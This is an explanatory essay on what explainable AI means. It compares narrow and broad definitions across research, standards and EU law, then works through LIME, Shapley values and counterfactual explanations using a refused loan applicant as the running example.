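# What explainable AI means: narrow and broad senses, and why research centres on supervised learning

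## The two senses of explainable AI and the terms they rest on

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) trace the term back half a century to expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. They call the present work a second wave, set off by the popularity of machine learning. Researchers broadly share the goal but disagree about how much it covers. Many use "XAI" in a narrow sense, for methods that show how or why a model reached an output. Others use it in a broad sense, for everything that helps people understand an AI system, including where its data came from and how often it goes wrong.

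### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a trained model to judge loan applications, and turns down an applicant named Bob on the model's recommendation. Bob is an example from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IBM's explanation toolkit, AI Explainability 360. The paper also describes what three audiences would want to know about such a model. A refused applicant wants the main reasons for the refusal and some idea of what would reverse it. A regulator wants to understand how the system behaves as a whole, to check that it complies with the law. A developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident, so as to improve it.

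How the model was built helps explain why they might need different things. The bank's developers start with records of past loans, called the training data. Each record pairs a description of a borrower, x (income, debts, payment history), with what the borrower later did, y (repaid or defaulted). The developers then run a program that searches for a function f whose output f(x) matches y as often as possible on these records, hoping it will also match for new borrowers. This is called supervised learning because each input comes with the correct output. The function f is a classifier, meaning that it puts every applicant into one of a fixed set of categories.

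A classifier simple enough for people to read is called an interpretable model. Short decision trees and small linear formulas are examples. Suppose f were the rule "refuse anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40 percent of income and who missed a payment in the past year". If Bob's repayments are 45 percent of his income and he missed a payment in March, he can see why the bank refused him, and that reducing his repayments to below 40 percent would let him get the loan. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, point out that in the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to explain credit decisions. As a result, they write, the industry relies mainly on models simple enough to serve as their own explanation.

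But f could also be a deep neural network, or several hundred decision trees whose votes a program adds up. Nobody could then follow by hand how Bob's figures lead to a refusal, even if they could inspect every number in the model. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box. Developers explain its outputs by applying a separate method to the finished model, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. One common form, feature attribution, scores each item in Bob's application by how much it contributed to the refusal. Another, the counterfactual explanation, states what change to the application would have turned the refusal into an approval. Most post-hoc methods approximate the model in some way, as Liao and Varshney note, so an explanation can differ from what the model computes.

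Which form is any use depends on who is asking. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of telling someone that the bank denied the loan because their credit score resembled another person's. An engineer might learn something from that; an applicant learns next to nothing. Vaughan and Wallach make the converse point about counterfactual explanations, which offer the applicant a way forward but may help a data scientist less in finding a fault in the model. In the banking scenario that Arya and colleagues work through, they accordingly match each person with a different method:

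- Bob gets an explanation built from the features of his own application.
- A loan officer checking an approval gets examples of similar customers whose loans the bank also approved.
- A bank executive gets a simple model that imitates the complex one and shows its general logic.

Seven years later, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes the same complaint about audience. It also uses credit scoring as its example, and argues that today's explanation tools produce output for developers and that people with no experience of machine learning find this output alien.

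### Reasons for decisions, or everything that helps

All three people in that scenario receive an explanation of f. In *Questioning the AI*, an interview study with designers of AI products, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) asked whether that is enough and stated the two senses. They wrote that in much of the machine-learning literature, XAI aims to make the reasons behind a model's decisions comprehensible to humans. On the broader view, which they favoured, explainability covers everything that makes models "transparent and understandable", including information about data and performance.

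Liao and Varshney made nearly the same distinction. Their narrow scope covers explanations of a model's processes or internals, and their broad scope covers all explanatory information about the model, including uncertainty as well as data and performance. The two narrow definitions differ slightly on cases like the executive's imitation model, which describes the classifier's general logic without giving the reason for any particular decision. It fits "processes" better than "reasons behind decisions". But both works treat such general descriptions as a standard XAI technique, so the narrow sense is best read as covering how or why a model reaches its outputs, whether that means one output or all of them.

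In the loan example, Bob's request is narrow because he wants the reasons for one output and the change that would alter it. The developer's request belongs to the broad sense because it concerns uncertainty, specifically where the model is more and less confident. The regulator needs both kinds of information. A description of the model's general logic would show whether it relies on a forbidden characteristic, but the regulator needs error rates to learn whether the model wrongly refuses good borrowers from one group more often than from another. A bank with only narrow techniques could therefore answer Bob but could not fully meet the developer's or the regulator's request.

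A stronger reason to care about the broad sense is that an explanation of f can be accurate and still mislead. Vaughan and Wallach retell a case from the 1990s, when researchers were trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. One of their models consisted of readable rules, one of which was that having asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. The researchers eventually worked out that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received excellent treatment and tended to recover, and that the training data recorded these recoveries. The rule described the model correctly, since the model did treat asthma as a good sign. But it was dangerous because the data reflected the extra treatment, which the researchers had to look outside the model to discover.

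The bank has a similar problem. It finds out whether people repay only when it lends to them, so its records contain no repayment outcomes for anyone it turned away. If Bob resembles the people it used to turn away, the model had few known outcomes for people like him to learn from. He could find this out from a plain description of the training data, but not from a feature attribution, however exact.

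Vaughan and Wallach conclude that datasets and performance metrics need to be understandable too, and that for some people and purposes they may matter more than the model. They call this "intelligibility". Terms vary a good deal in this literature, and standards bodies and legislators have produced rival definitions of their own. In 2020 Liao put data and performance under "explainability", but in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) used "transparency" as the umbrella term. They treat explanations as one of four approaches to transparency, alongside model reporting, published evaluation results and the communication of uncertainty. They associate explanations mainly with a mechanistic understanding of how a system works, and model reporting with a functional understanding of what it can do.

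In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) reserved "XAI" for the narrow sense, research dedicated to explaining a model's predictions, and coined "Holistic XAI" for the wider programme. That programme has six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, and the channel through which explanations reach the user. In their view, existing XAI work deals mainly with the output.

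These authors largely agree that people need more than the reasons for an output, so some of their disagreement is about whether to call the rest "explanation". The word still matters in practice, because a supplier that promises a bank "explainable AI" could mean a set of feature attributions or full documentation of the data and the error rates.

### More information and more kinds of system

Everything so far concerns only models trained on data. When Liao and her colleagues spoke of everything that makes models understandable, they included more kinds of information but still meant only machine-learning models.

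The object can widen as well. Liao and Varshney separately note that most XAI work, including their own chapter, deals with machine-learning models, but that explainable planning, multi-agent systems and robotics are emerging areas. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It need not learn from past cases with correct answers attached, so there may be no f in the sense used above. It can still be hard to understand, because the search may cover far more possibilities than a person could check. The descriptions of actions it works from also usually simplify the real world, so a plan that is provably optimal under those descriptions may not be optimal in practice.

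Suppose a hospital delivery robot takes the long route to a ward, and a nurse asks why. The lift on the short route is out of use until nine, and the delivery is due at half past eight. Like Bob, the nurse is asking for the reason for a decision, though the robot has little in common with the bank's classifier.

Now suppose that the bank publishes a datasheet, a document recording where its training data came from, how many borrowers the data covers, which groups it under-represents and what biases it may carry. The datasheet adds a new type of information about the same classifier. Either kind of widening can occur without the other, and a grid shows the four combinations.

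| | Reasons for an output | Other information about the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Loan classifier** | The items in Bob's application that counted most towards refusal | A datasheet for the past loans; error rates for each group of applicants |
| **Delivery robot with a planner** | The closed lift and the deadline that made the long route the better one | How often its plans failed in trials; which obstacles its map leaves out |

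The most common form of the narrow sense is in the top left cell. The datasheet is to its right, and the robot's justification is below it. Only the bottom right cell requires both extensions.

Published proposals show the same independence. Holistic XAI includes about as much information as any scheme could, yet all six of its components are parts of a data-analysis workflow that ends in a trained model, and a robot's route has no obvious place in it. An approach can also be narrow in both the information it includes and the systems it covers. According to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), the vast majority of techniques assume that explaining means showing how a system uses the attributes it observes to produce its current answer. The paper has a separate term, "Model" explanations, for those that also include how the model arose from its training data. The usual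 assumption leaves out the training data. It also implies a system that takes in attributes and returns an answer, which describes a classifier very well but a planner much less well, because a planner's output is a course of action to be carried out over time.

The complaint that XAI research is too narrow can therefore mean either that researchers neglect data, performance and limits, or that they neglect systems other than trained predictors. Evidence for one claim does not support the other.

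### Arguing for the broad view, reviewing the narrow techniques

Researchers can endorse the broad sense of explainable AI and still work in the narrow one, as Liao and Varshney do in their chapter. They call a broad view necessary because people who use AI applications often want to understand the system and its behaviour as a whole. But they limit their review of techniques to the narrow scope because, they say, the technical challenges commonly lie in how hard model internals are to understand.

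Their guide to matching users' questions with methods follows the same pattern. For questions about why a model gave an output, or what would change it, the guide lists mostly named algorithms. For questions about data, performance and the scope of the output, it lists mostly familiar measures such as accuracy and documentation such as datasheets, which suggests that answering these questions takes careful reporting rather than new algorithms.

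Among the IBM products covered in the interviews by Liao and colleagues, 68.8 percent came with descriptive explanations of the data or the algorithm, and only 37.5 percent explained individual decisions. This is consistent with descriptions being easier to supply, although the sample comes from a single company and the difference could also reflect what customers asked for.

The division of labour is less clear than it looks in the guide, though. Arya and colleagues' classification of methods separates explaining data from explaining a model, and their toolkit includes algorithms for explaining data, including one that picks a small set of representative examples to summarise a dataset. In their comparison of nine toolkits, only theirs was credited with explaining data. The comparison dates from 2019 and was made by the toolkit's own developers, but it suggests that explaining data poses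 its own technical problems, to which toolkit builders had paid little attention.

The argument from difficulty applies only to the choice of information. It doesn't justify restricting explainable AI to machine-learning models, since a planner's search can also be too hard for anyone to follow. Liao and Varshney's only comment on that restriction is that most of the work is on machine learning.

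## What researchers, standards bodies and laws count as an explanation

Whether an error rate or a robot's choice of route belongs to explainable AI depends partly on whose definition one uses. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) presents four definitions of "explanation" and states that no universally applicable one exists. The definitions are easier to compare if one identifies four things in each: the system to be understood, the aspect of it, the audience, and the purpose.

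### End users, audiences and why-questions

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the US defence research agency's programme, covers all four. The system is one built with machine learning. The audience is an end user who depends on its output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation. The purpose is to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The aspects to be explained include individual decisions, but DARPA also wanted users to understand the system's strengths and weaknesses, anticipate its behaviour and perhaps correct its mistakes.

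That is more than the narrow sense of explainable AI, since strengths and weaknesses concern performance. The call also went beyond classifiers. One of its two areas of test problems concerned policies for a simulated autonomous system, where a policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each state. But developers had to obtain those policies by machine learning, so the call excluded hand-built planners. Bob, the refused loan applicant, is also a doubtful case, because the classifier's output affects him but he never uses the classifier.

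In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) objected that this wording mentions only understanding and trust. People may also want an explanation to check that a model is fair, to learn about causes, or to judge whether the model will work elsewhere. The survey starts from a dictionary definition of an explanation as details or reasons that make something clear. Which details to give, and whether they make anything clear, depend on the listener. The survey therefore defines an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

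This definition handles audiences better, since Bob now qualifies as easily as the analyst. It is weaker on the question of purpose, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reject a shorter definition for omitting the purpose and then leave it implicit in their own. The word "produces" suggests that the system explains itself, which does not fit the post-hoc methods that fill much of their survey. "Functioning" most naturally refers to how a model works, not how often it is right.

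Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on philosophy and psychology and treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such questions are contrastive, in that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. If Bob asks why the bank refused him a loan instead of granting one, the answer may be his debts. If he asks why it refused him and not his brother, who has the same debts, the answer may be the payment he missed in March. A complete list of causes would answer neither question well, because people expect the explainer to pick out the one or two causes that matter to them.

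Miller restricts the aspect to be explained more tightly than DARPA does, since he is concerned with the causes of decisions. He also reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause accompanies them, which is a reason against offering Bob an error rate. However, he allows a much broader range of systems. He counts both categories and choices of action as "decisions", and the agent may be of any kind.

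He also describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between asking why in the sense of how something came about and asking why in the sense of what it is for. Physics explains how planets came to be spherical, while a designer's intention explains what the spherical shape of ball bearings is for. Explanations of classifiers mostly answer the first kind of question, since the bank's model has no goal when it refuses Bob. A nurse who asks why the delivery robot took a detour wants to know what the detour was for, and the planner's goal can explain that. This difference is a reason to doubt that techniques for explaining classifiers will work unchanged for planners.

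### A definition with blanks to fill in

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines and found that definitions disagreed about what a system should explain, to whom and in which circumstances. They worked with a group of philosophers and psychologists to write a definition that leaves all three open: a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A, in a context C, if and only if there is an explainer who, by giving A some body of information, enables A to understand X in C. The context includes the task, the stakes and the time available.

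On this account, "explainable", like "nearby", means little until one says what it is relative to. The narrow and broad senses of explainable AI assign different values to S, X, A and C. In the narrow sense, S might be the loan classifier, X its decision to refuse Bob, A Bob himself, and C the week after the refusal. The term can be broadened to cover more kinds of information, as when S is still the classifier but X is its accuracy and A is a regulator. It can also be broadened to cover other kinds of system, as when S is the delivery robot, X its choice of the long route, and A the nurse, who is still asking for the reasons behind a decision.

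The aspects Chazette and colleagues found in the literature include a system's decisions, inner logic, internal parameters, intentions, behaviour and predictive accuracy, as well as its knowledge about its user or the world. Published accounts of explainability therefore covered performance by 2021. The origin of the training data is not on the list, although the definition would allow it.

*Exploring Explainability* builds on earlier work about software in physical machines, including the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019). The report uses the example of a driver whose navigation system proposes a route that seems implausible but avoids an accident on the motorway. The full log of traffic messages and a symbol on the map both contain this information, but a driver could hardly use the log and might not recognise the symbol. The report therefore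 distinguishes information from its representation. A representation explains something to a group only if it makes any representative member of that group understand it.

That test is demanding. If one typical applicant reads the bank's letter and is still baffled, the letter is not an explanation for applicants. Leue and colleagues prefer a weaker condition, under which an explanation need only contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. A feature attribution that helps Bob a little would count as an explanation under their definition, which also includes the purpose, missing from the 2021 definition. The purposes they mention include trust and customer satisfaction. A bank could presumably achieve either with a false explanation, so it is sensible that they also propose to include correctness in the definition.

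*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) allows the explanation to come from the system itself, another system or a human expert, provided that the audience has access to it. A bank's opaque model might then count as explainable because the bank employs someone who can explain it. Explainability therefore depends on the people and other systems around a model as well as the model itself, and cannot be determined by inspecting the model alone.

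Authors often choose in advance which kind of system they will explain. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) limit their survey to models that classify or predict from statistical associations, and use "XAI" for that restricted subject "for simplicity". They add that the AI community takes a broader view, but a reader would not learn this from the rest of the survey.

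### Five items under five definitions

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The report describes this definition as deliberately broad. "Process" includes the system's design, its documentation and information about the data behind it, and the report covers every AI technique, not only machine learning.

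The table applies the five definitions to five candidate explanations. None of the works does this, so several entries are judgements about how to interpret the definitions' wording.

| | DARPA | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Miller | Chazette and colleagues | Phillips and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution for Bob's refusal | Yes | Yes, if the audience finds it clear | Yes, once it answers "why this and not that?" | Yes; the aspect is the decision | Yes |
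| Short decision tree | Yes | Yes | Only when someone uses it to answer a question | Yes; the aspect is the inner logic | Yes |
| Accuracy report | Yes, as a guide to strengths and weaknesses | Doubtful; it does not describe functioning | No | Yes; the aspect is performance | Yes |
| Datasheet for the training data | Only where it reveals a weakness | Doubtful, for the same reason | Only in answer to a further question | Yes, if the data count as an aspect of the system | Yes, as part of the process |
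| Justification of a planner's route | Only if the system learned its behaviour | The wording fits, but the survey covers machine learning | Yes | Yes; the aspect is the decision or intention | Yes |

All the sources accept feature attribution as an explanation, at least on conditions, which may be partly why it looks like the standard case of explainable AI. DARPA's wording includes an accuracy report but excludes a hand-built planner's route, while Miller's account does the reverse. Neither is broader than the other, because they widen the narrow sense in different directions, which the loan classifier and the delivery robot illustrate.

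### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Much of the literature uses these three words loosely, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain. They want "interpretability" to be passive, meaning how far a model makes sense to an observer as it stands, and "explainability" to be active, covering anything a model does to clarify its workings. A short decision tree would then be interpretable, and a neural network with an attribution method attached would be explainable. The distinction is useful, but their glossary then departs from it by defining interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human, which sounds active.

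Others define these terms differently. Miller uses "interpretability" or "explainability" for designing a system so that people can understand its decisions, and reserves "explanation" for telling people about those decisions. Belle and Papantonis call a model transparent when a human understands its inner workings. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) separates transparency from understanding, using the example of an object falling off a table. The whole event is visible, but how well people understand it depends on how much physics they know.

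ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology (2022), defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a system's results in a way humans can understand. This matches the narrow sense of explainable AI. Much of the broad sense falls under what the standard calls transparency, which means making appropriate information about the system, such as its performance, limitations and data sources, available to the people concerned.

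NIST, the American standards institute, defines the terms differently from ISO. It lists a separate report by David Broniatowski, from April 2021, on the psychological foundations of explainability and interpretability. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user. The factors behind Bob's refusal would fall under explainability in ISO's terms, but the framework splits them between explainability and interpretability. The framework's explainability is also much narrower than the deliberately broad notion of explanation NIST published in 2021.

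### Questions about data, models and decisions

Sorting questions may work better than sorting terms. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise", divides the questions that XAI methods address into three groups, with two questions in each:

- Data ("what?"): what explains the distribution of the data, and which underlying factors generate it?
- Model ("how?"): how does the model turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
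- Decision ("why?"): why did the model make this decision for this input, and would a different input have changed it?

A question's group depends on what it is about, not how it is worded. "Why are most successful applicants male?" begins with "why", but Karimi classes it as a question about data because the answer lies in the world that the records describe. An applicant who asks how to reverse a refusal is asking about a decision.

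The paper argues more broadly that all six questions are causal. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how each depends on its causes. A person with a correct model can work out what the data will look like, what would happen if somebody changed a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case had things been different. These three kinds of inference correspond to the three groups of questions. Karimi argues that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for accurate and complete answers, and attributes the field's disputes to its neglect of such models.

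The sufficiency half of the argument shows less than it seems to, because the paper defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees exactly with the true causal model. The true causal model therefore supplies such answers by definition. But the classification does not depend on the theorem, and it correctly treats questions about data as questions for explainable AI.

The paper treats the model as a function f from inputs X to outputs Y, as in the loan example, so its scheme does not naturally cover a planner's route. It does not naturally cover an accuracy report either, because comparing the model's outputs with what really happened answers none of the six questions. A datasheet fits only in part. It may help to explain why few women appear in the bank's records, but the name of whoever collected the records is not a causal factor behind the data. The scheme is therefore broader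 than the narrow sense only in that it also covers the data.

### What official texts ask for

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for systems that have to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
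- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy, which others call faithfulness, is separate from whether the decision was right. The bank might wrongly refuse Bob and still accurately describe how its model reached that decision. Accuracy can also conflict with the requirement that explanations be meaningful, since an exact account of a complicated model may be useless to Bob, while a simple one leaves things out. The knowledge limits principle is largely about how a system behaves rather than how it explains itself. A program built to classify birds should decline to name a species when shown an apple. Similarly, a lender's model would have to detect when an applicant is unlike anyone in its records.

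Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute published joint guidance in 2020, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which describes six types of explanation. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision. A responsibility explanation identifies who develops and runs the system and whom to ask for a human review, so a name and a telephone number might be enough. The other four deal with the data used, the steps taken to keep decisions fair, the safety and performance of the system, and its impact on individuals and society. Only the rationale type clearly fits the narrow sense of explanation.

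European Union law is stricter. The most important provision for someone like Bob is currently Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Companies and their customers disagreed about how much that requires, and the EU Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step of the computation. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result might be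 enough.

That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the court came close to endorsing a standard technique of narrow XAI. The right is also narrow in what it covers. It concerns the logic of a decision about a particular person, so an accuracy report would not satisfy it.

The EU's AI Act requires more information, for more audiences. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three sets of duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring. Under Article 11, providers must prepare technical documentation of the system's design, logic and performance. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions for the organisations that use the system, covering its capabilities and limitations, how to interpret its output and how humans should oversee it. Under Article 86, those organisations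 must give people affected by a decision a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

A bank that uses a bought-in credit model would thus receive mostly broad information from its supplier, but would owe Bob something much closer to a narrow explanation. It is not certain that the bank owes him this yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", published in *The National Law Review* in July 2026, reported that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Articles 11, 13 and 14 therefore do not apply yet. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it protects only people affected by high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether Bob could rely on it before the postponed rules apply, though he can already use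 his GDPR right.

Sovrano and colleagues argue that there is a gap between this body of law and XAI, which researchers often define as the technical explanation of algorithms. Lawmakers want explanations to support accountability, human control and people's rights. The audience also differs, because a legal explanation need not suit each individual and may address a category such as the average customer. It can therefore satisfy the law even if a particular customer doesn't understand it. Sovrano and colleagues then turn to the narrow techniques, much as Liao and Varshney did, and score only post-hoc methods for black-box models against the Act.

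### Whether everything becomes an explanation

If a feature attribution, an error rate, a datasheet and a telephone number are all explanations, the word seems to cover any true statement about a system. The NIST definition is nearly that broad. Its first principle sets no standard of quality, so a bank could apparently satisfy it by sending a customer a printout of every parameter in the model.

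The best reply is that the audience's question limits what counts as an explanation. Sovrano and colleagues use a definition from ordinary-language philosophy, in which an explanation helps somebody understand by answering a question, asked or implied. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) lists five modern philosophical theories of explanation and finds that all except causal realism treat explaining as pragmatic. Phillips and colleagues similarly say in their second principle that the audience and the purpose determine what is worth including. The printout does not count as an explanation because it does not help Bob understand why the bank refused him.

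Miller illustrates this with an invented dialogue. A program has labelled a picture as a spider, and a user asks why it did not say beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites its training data, in which almost all the eight-legged animals were spiders. Asked why it did not consider an octopus, it says that its function is only to classify arthropods. The answers move from the reasons for an output to the data and then to the system's limits. Each fact counts as an explanation because it answers the question just asked, and it would have been irrelevant to the question before.

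This reply meets the objection in individual cases, but it puts no limit on which questions people may ask, so it cannot define a field of research. Somebody counting papers on explainable AI could not use it to decide whether to include a paper on measuring error rates, because the answer would depend on who is asking. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* anticipates that particular industries will eventually settle what needs to be explainable to whom, after which "explainable" alone could refer to a known standard. European credit decisions are perhaps closest to having such a standard, since the court in C-203/22 specified who may ask and what kind of answer they must get.

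## The narrow sense: explaining one decision of a trained classifier

The ruling in C-203/22 entitles people like Bob to learn how a company got from their data to a result. Researchers in explainable AI in the narrow sense study almost the same problem in a more abstract form. Training is over, so the classifier is a fixed function f from a set of possible inputs X to a set of outputs Y. The task is to explain why f gives the output f(x) for one input x, such as Bob's application. If f is a black box, the explanation has to come from a post-hoc method.

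Many post-hoc methods only query f, which means they submit inputs and read the outputs. A bank can therefore apply them to a model whose workings the supplier keeps secret, and can keep using them if it later changes the model. These methods usually produce either a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose f estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. Bob scores 0.40. For simplicity, suppose also that f uses only his income and debts. His score would be 0.50 without either figure, 0.70 with his income alone, 0.30 with his debts alone, and 0.40 with both. A classifier normally cannot run with a figure missing, so a program fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. The 0.50 is therefore the average score of all applicants.

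### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Even if no simple model can imitate f everywhere, they reasoned, one may imitate it well enough close to x. LIME looks for such a model in four steps:

1. Describe x as a row of switches, one for each item that a person would recognise. In a text these are the words, in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, and for Bob they are his income and his debts.
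2. Switch off random selections of items and query f for the score of each altered version.
3. Weight each version by how close it is to x.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, using no more than K items. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where π_x is the weight of each altered version, which falls off exponentially with the square of its distance from x. L takes the squared gap between f and g for each version, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues make infinite as soon as g uses more than K items.

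Bob's application has only four versions. Suppose the weight halves with each item switched off, from 1 for the full application to 1/4 for the version with neither item. The best-fitting formula then starts at 0.544, adds 0.133 for income and subtracts 0.267 for debt, which gives 0.41, slightly above Bob's real score of 0.40. The formula doesn't match the score exactly because f is not linear here. Bob's income raises the score by 0.20 when his debts are switched off but by only 0.10 when they are included, and a linear formula must use one number for both cases. If all four versions had equal weight, the coefficients would be +0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt, and the total would be 0.425. The explanation therefore depends partly on a choice of weights that has nothing to do with the bank's model.

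Real applications have too many combinations to try, so LIME uses a sample. With 5,000 altered versions of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

They claimed only that g matches f near x, and admitted that it sometimes fails even there. If f bends sharply around x, no linear formula will fit. The switches can also be too crude. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", hiding patches of a picture cannot show that its colour was the reason. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a linear formula can output values that are not probabilities, such as 1.2. Rescaling the scores before fitting fixes this, but the coefficients then no longer describe changes in the probability.

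### Shapley values: dividing the score between features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a formula from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as the players and the score as the winnings. If F is the set of all n features and v(S) is the score when f has only the features in S, the contribution of feature i is

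φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the score once f has the features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, φ_i is what the feature adds on average over every order in which f could receive the features. With two features there are only two orders:

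| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.25 |

The two contributions sum to −0.10, which is exactly the fall from the average applicant's 0.50 to Bob's 0.40.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to explain a score as a sum of contributions with all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the score, a feature missing from the input contributes nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature counts for more, its contribution does not fall. LIME with its usual weights does not guarantee the first or third property, and in Bob's case the score given by its coefficients was off by 0.01.

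The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of features. Two features require four scores, and thirty require more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights with which LIME's regression yields Shapley values, so a program can estimate the values from a sample.

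The estimates commonly assume that features vary independently. To find Bob's score with his income alone, the program therefore fills in debts from all applicants, not just those with similar incomes. If high earners tend to borrow more, some of the combinations it scores will match no actual applicant. Using only the debts of people with similar incomes could change the 0.70, which would change both contributions.

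### Counterfactuals: searching for the nearest approval

A contribution of −0.25 does not tell Bob how much of his debt he would have to pay off. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people that information directly, in the form of the smallest change to the input that would have produced a better result. To find it, a program looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

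λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score Bob needs, d measures how far x′ is from his real application, and λ sets how much a missed target counts. The program starts from a random x′, reduces the total step by step, and raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It then repeats the search from other starting points and keeps the best result. The optimiser that Wachter and colleagues used follows the slope of f, so it works on models such as neural networks, whose slope a program can calculate. It therefore needs somewhat more than the ability to query f.

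Their recommended distance divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation), then adds up the results. This favours changing only a few features. Suppose Bob earns $40,000 and owes $12,000, and the search finds two inputs that score 0.50. In one he owes $9,000, and in the other he earns $49,000. If debts typically vary by $4,000 and incomes by $10,000, the distances are 3,000/4,000 = 0.75 and 9,000/10,000 = 0.90. The nearer input gives the explanation: "You were refused because you owe $12,000. If you had owed $9,000 and earned the same, we would have approved the loan." This explanation could not have been derived from the four scores used for the Shapley values, because it depends on what f does at debt levels Bob does not have.

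The nearest change may be one the person cannot make, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several. A poor measure of distance can also produce nonsense. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results, using data that coded white as 0 and black as 1. When they measured distance by plain squared differences, the search proposed changing students' race to values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which was evidence that the predictions depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

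### What these answers leave out

All three calculations use f, Bob's application and altered versions of it, and SHAP also uses other applicants' incomes and debts to fill gaps. None of them uses the record of who repaid, so Bob's contributions would still be +0.15 and −0.25 if f were wrong about half of the people like him. He also doesn't learn from the calculations which past loans the bank used to train the model, or whether he would have repaid.

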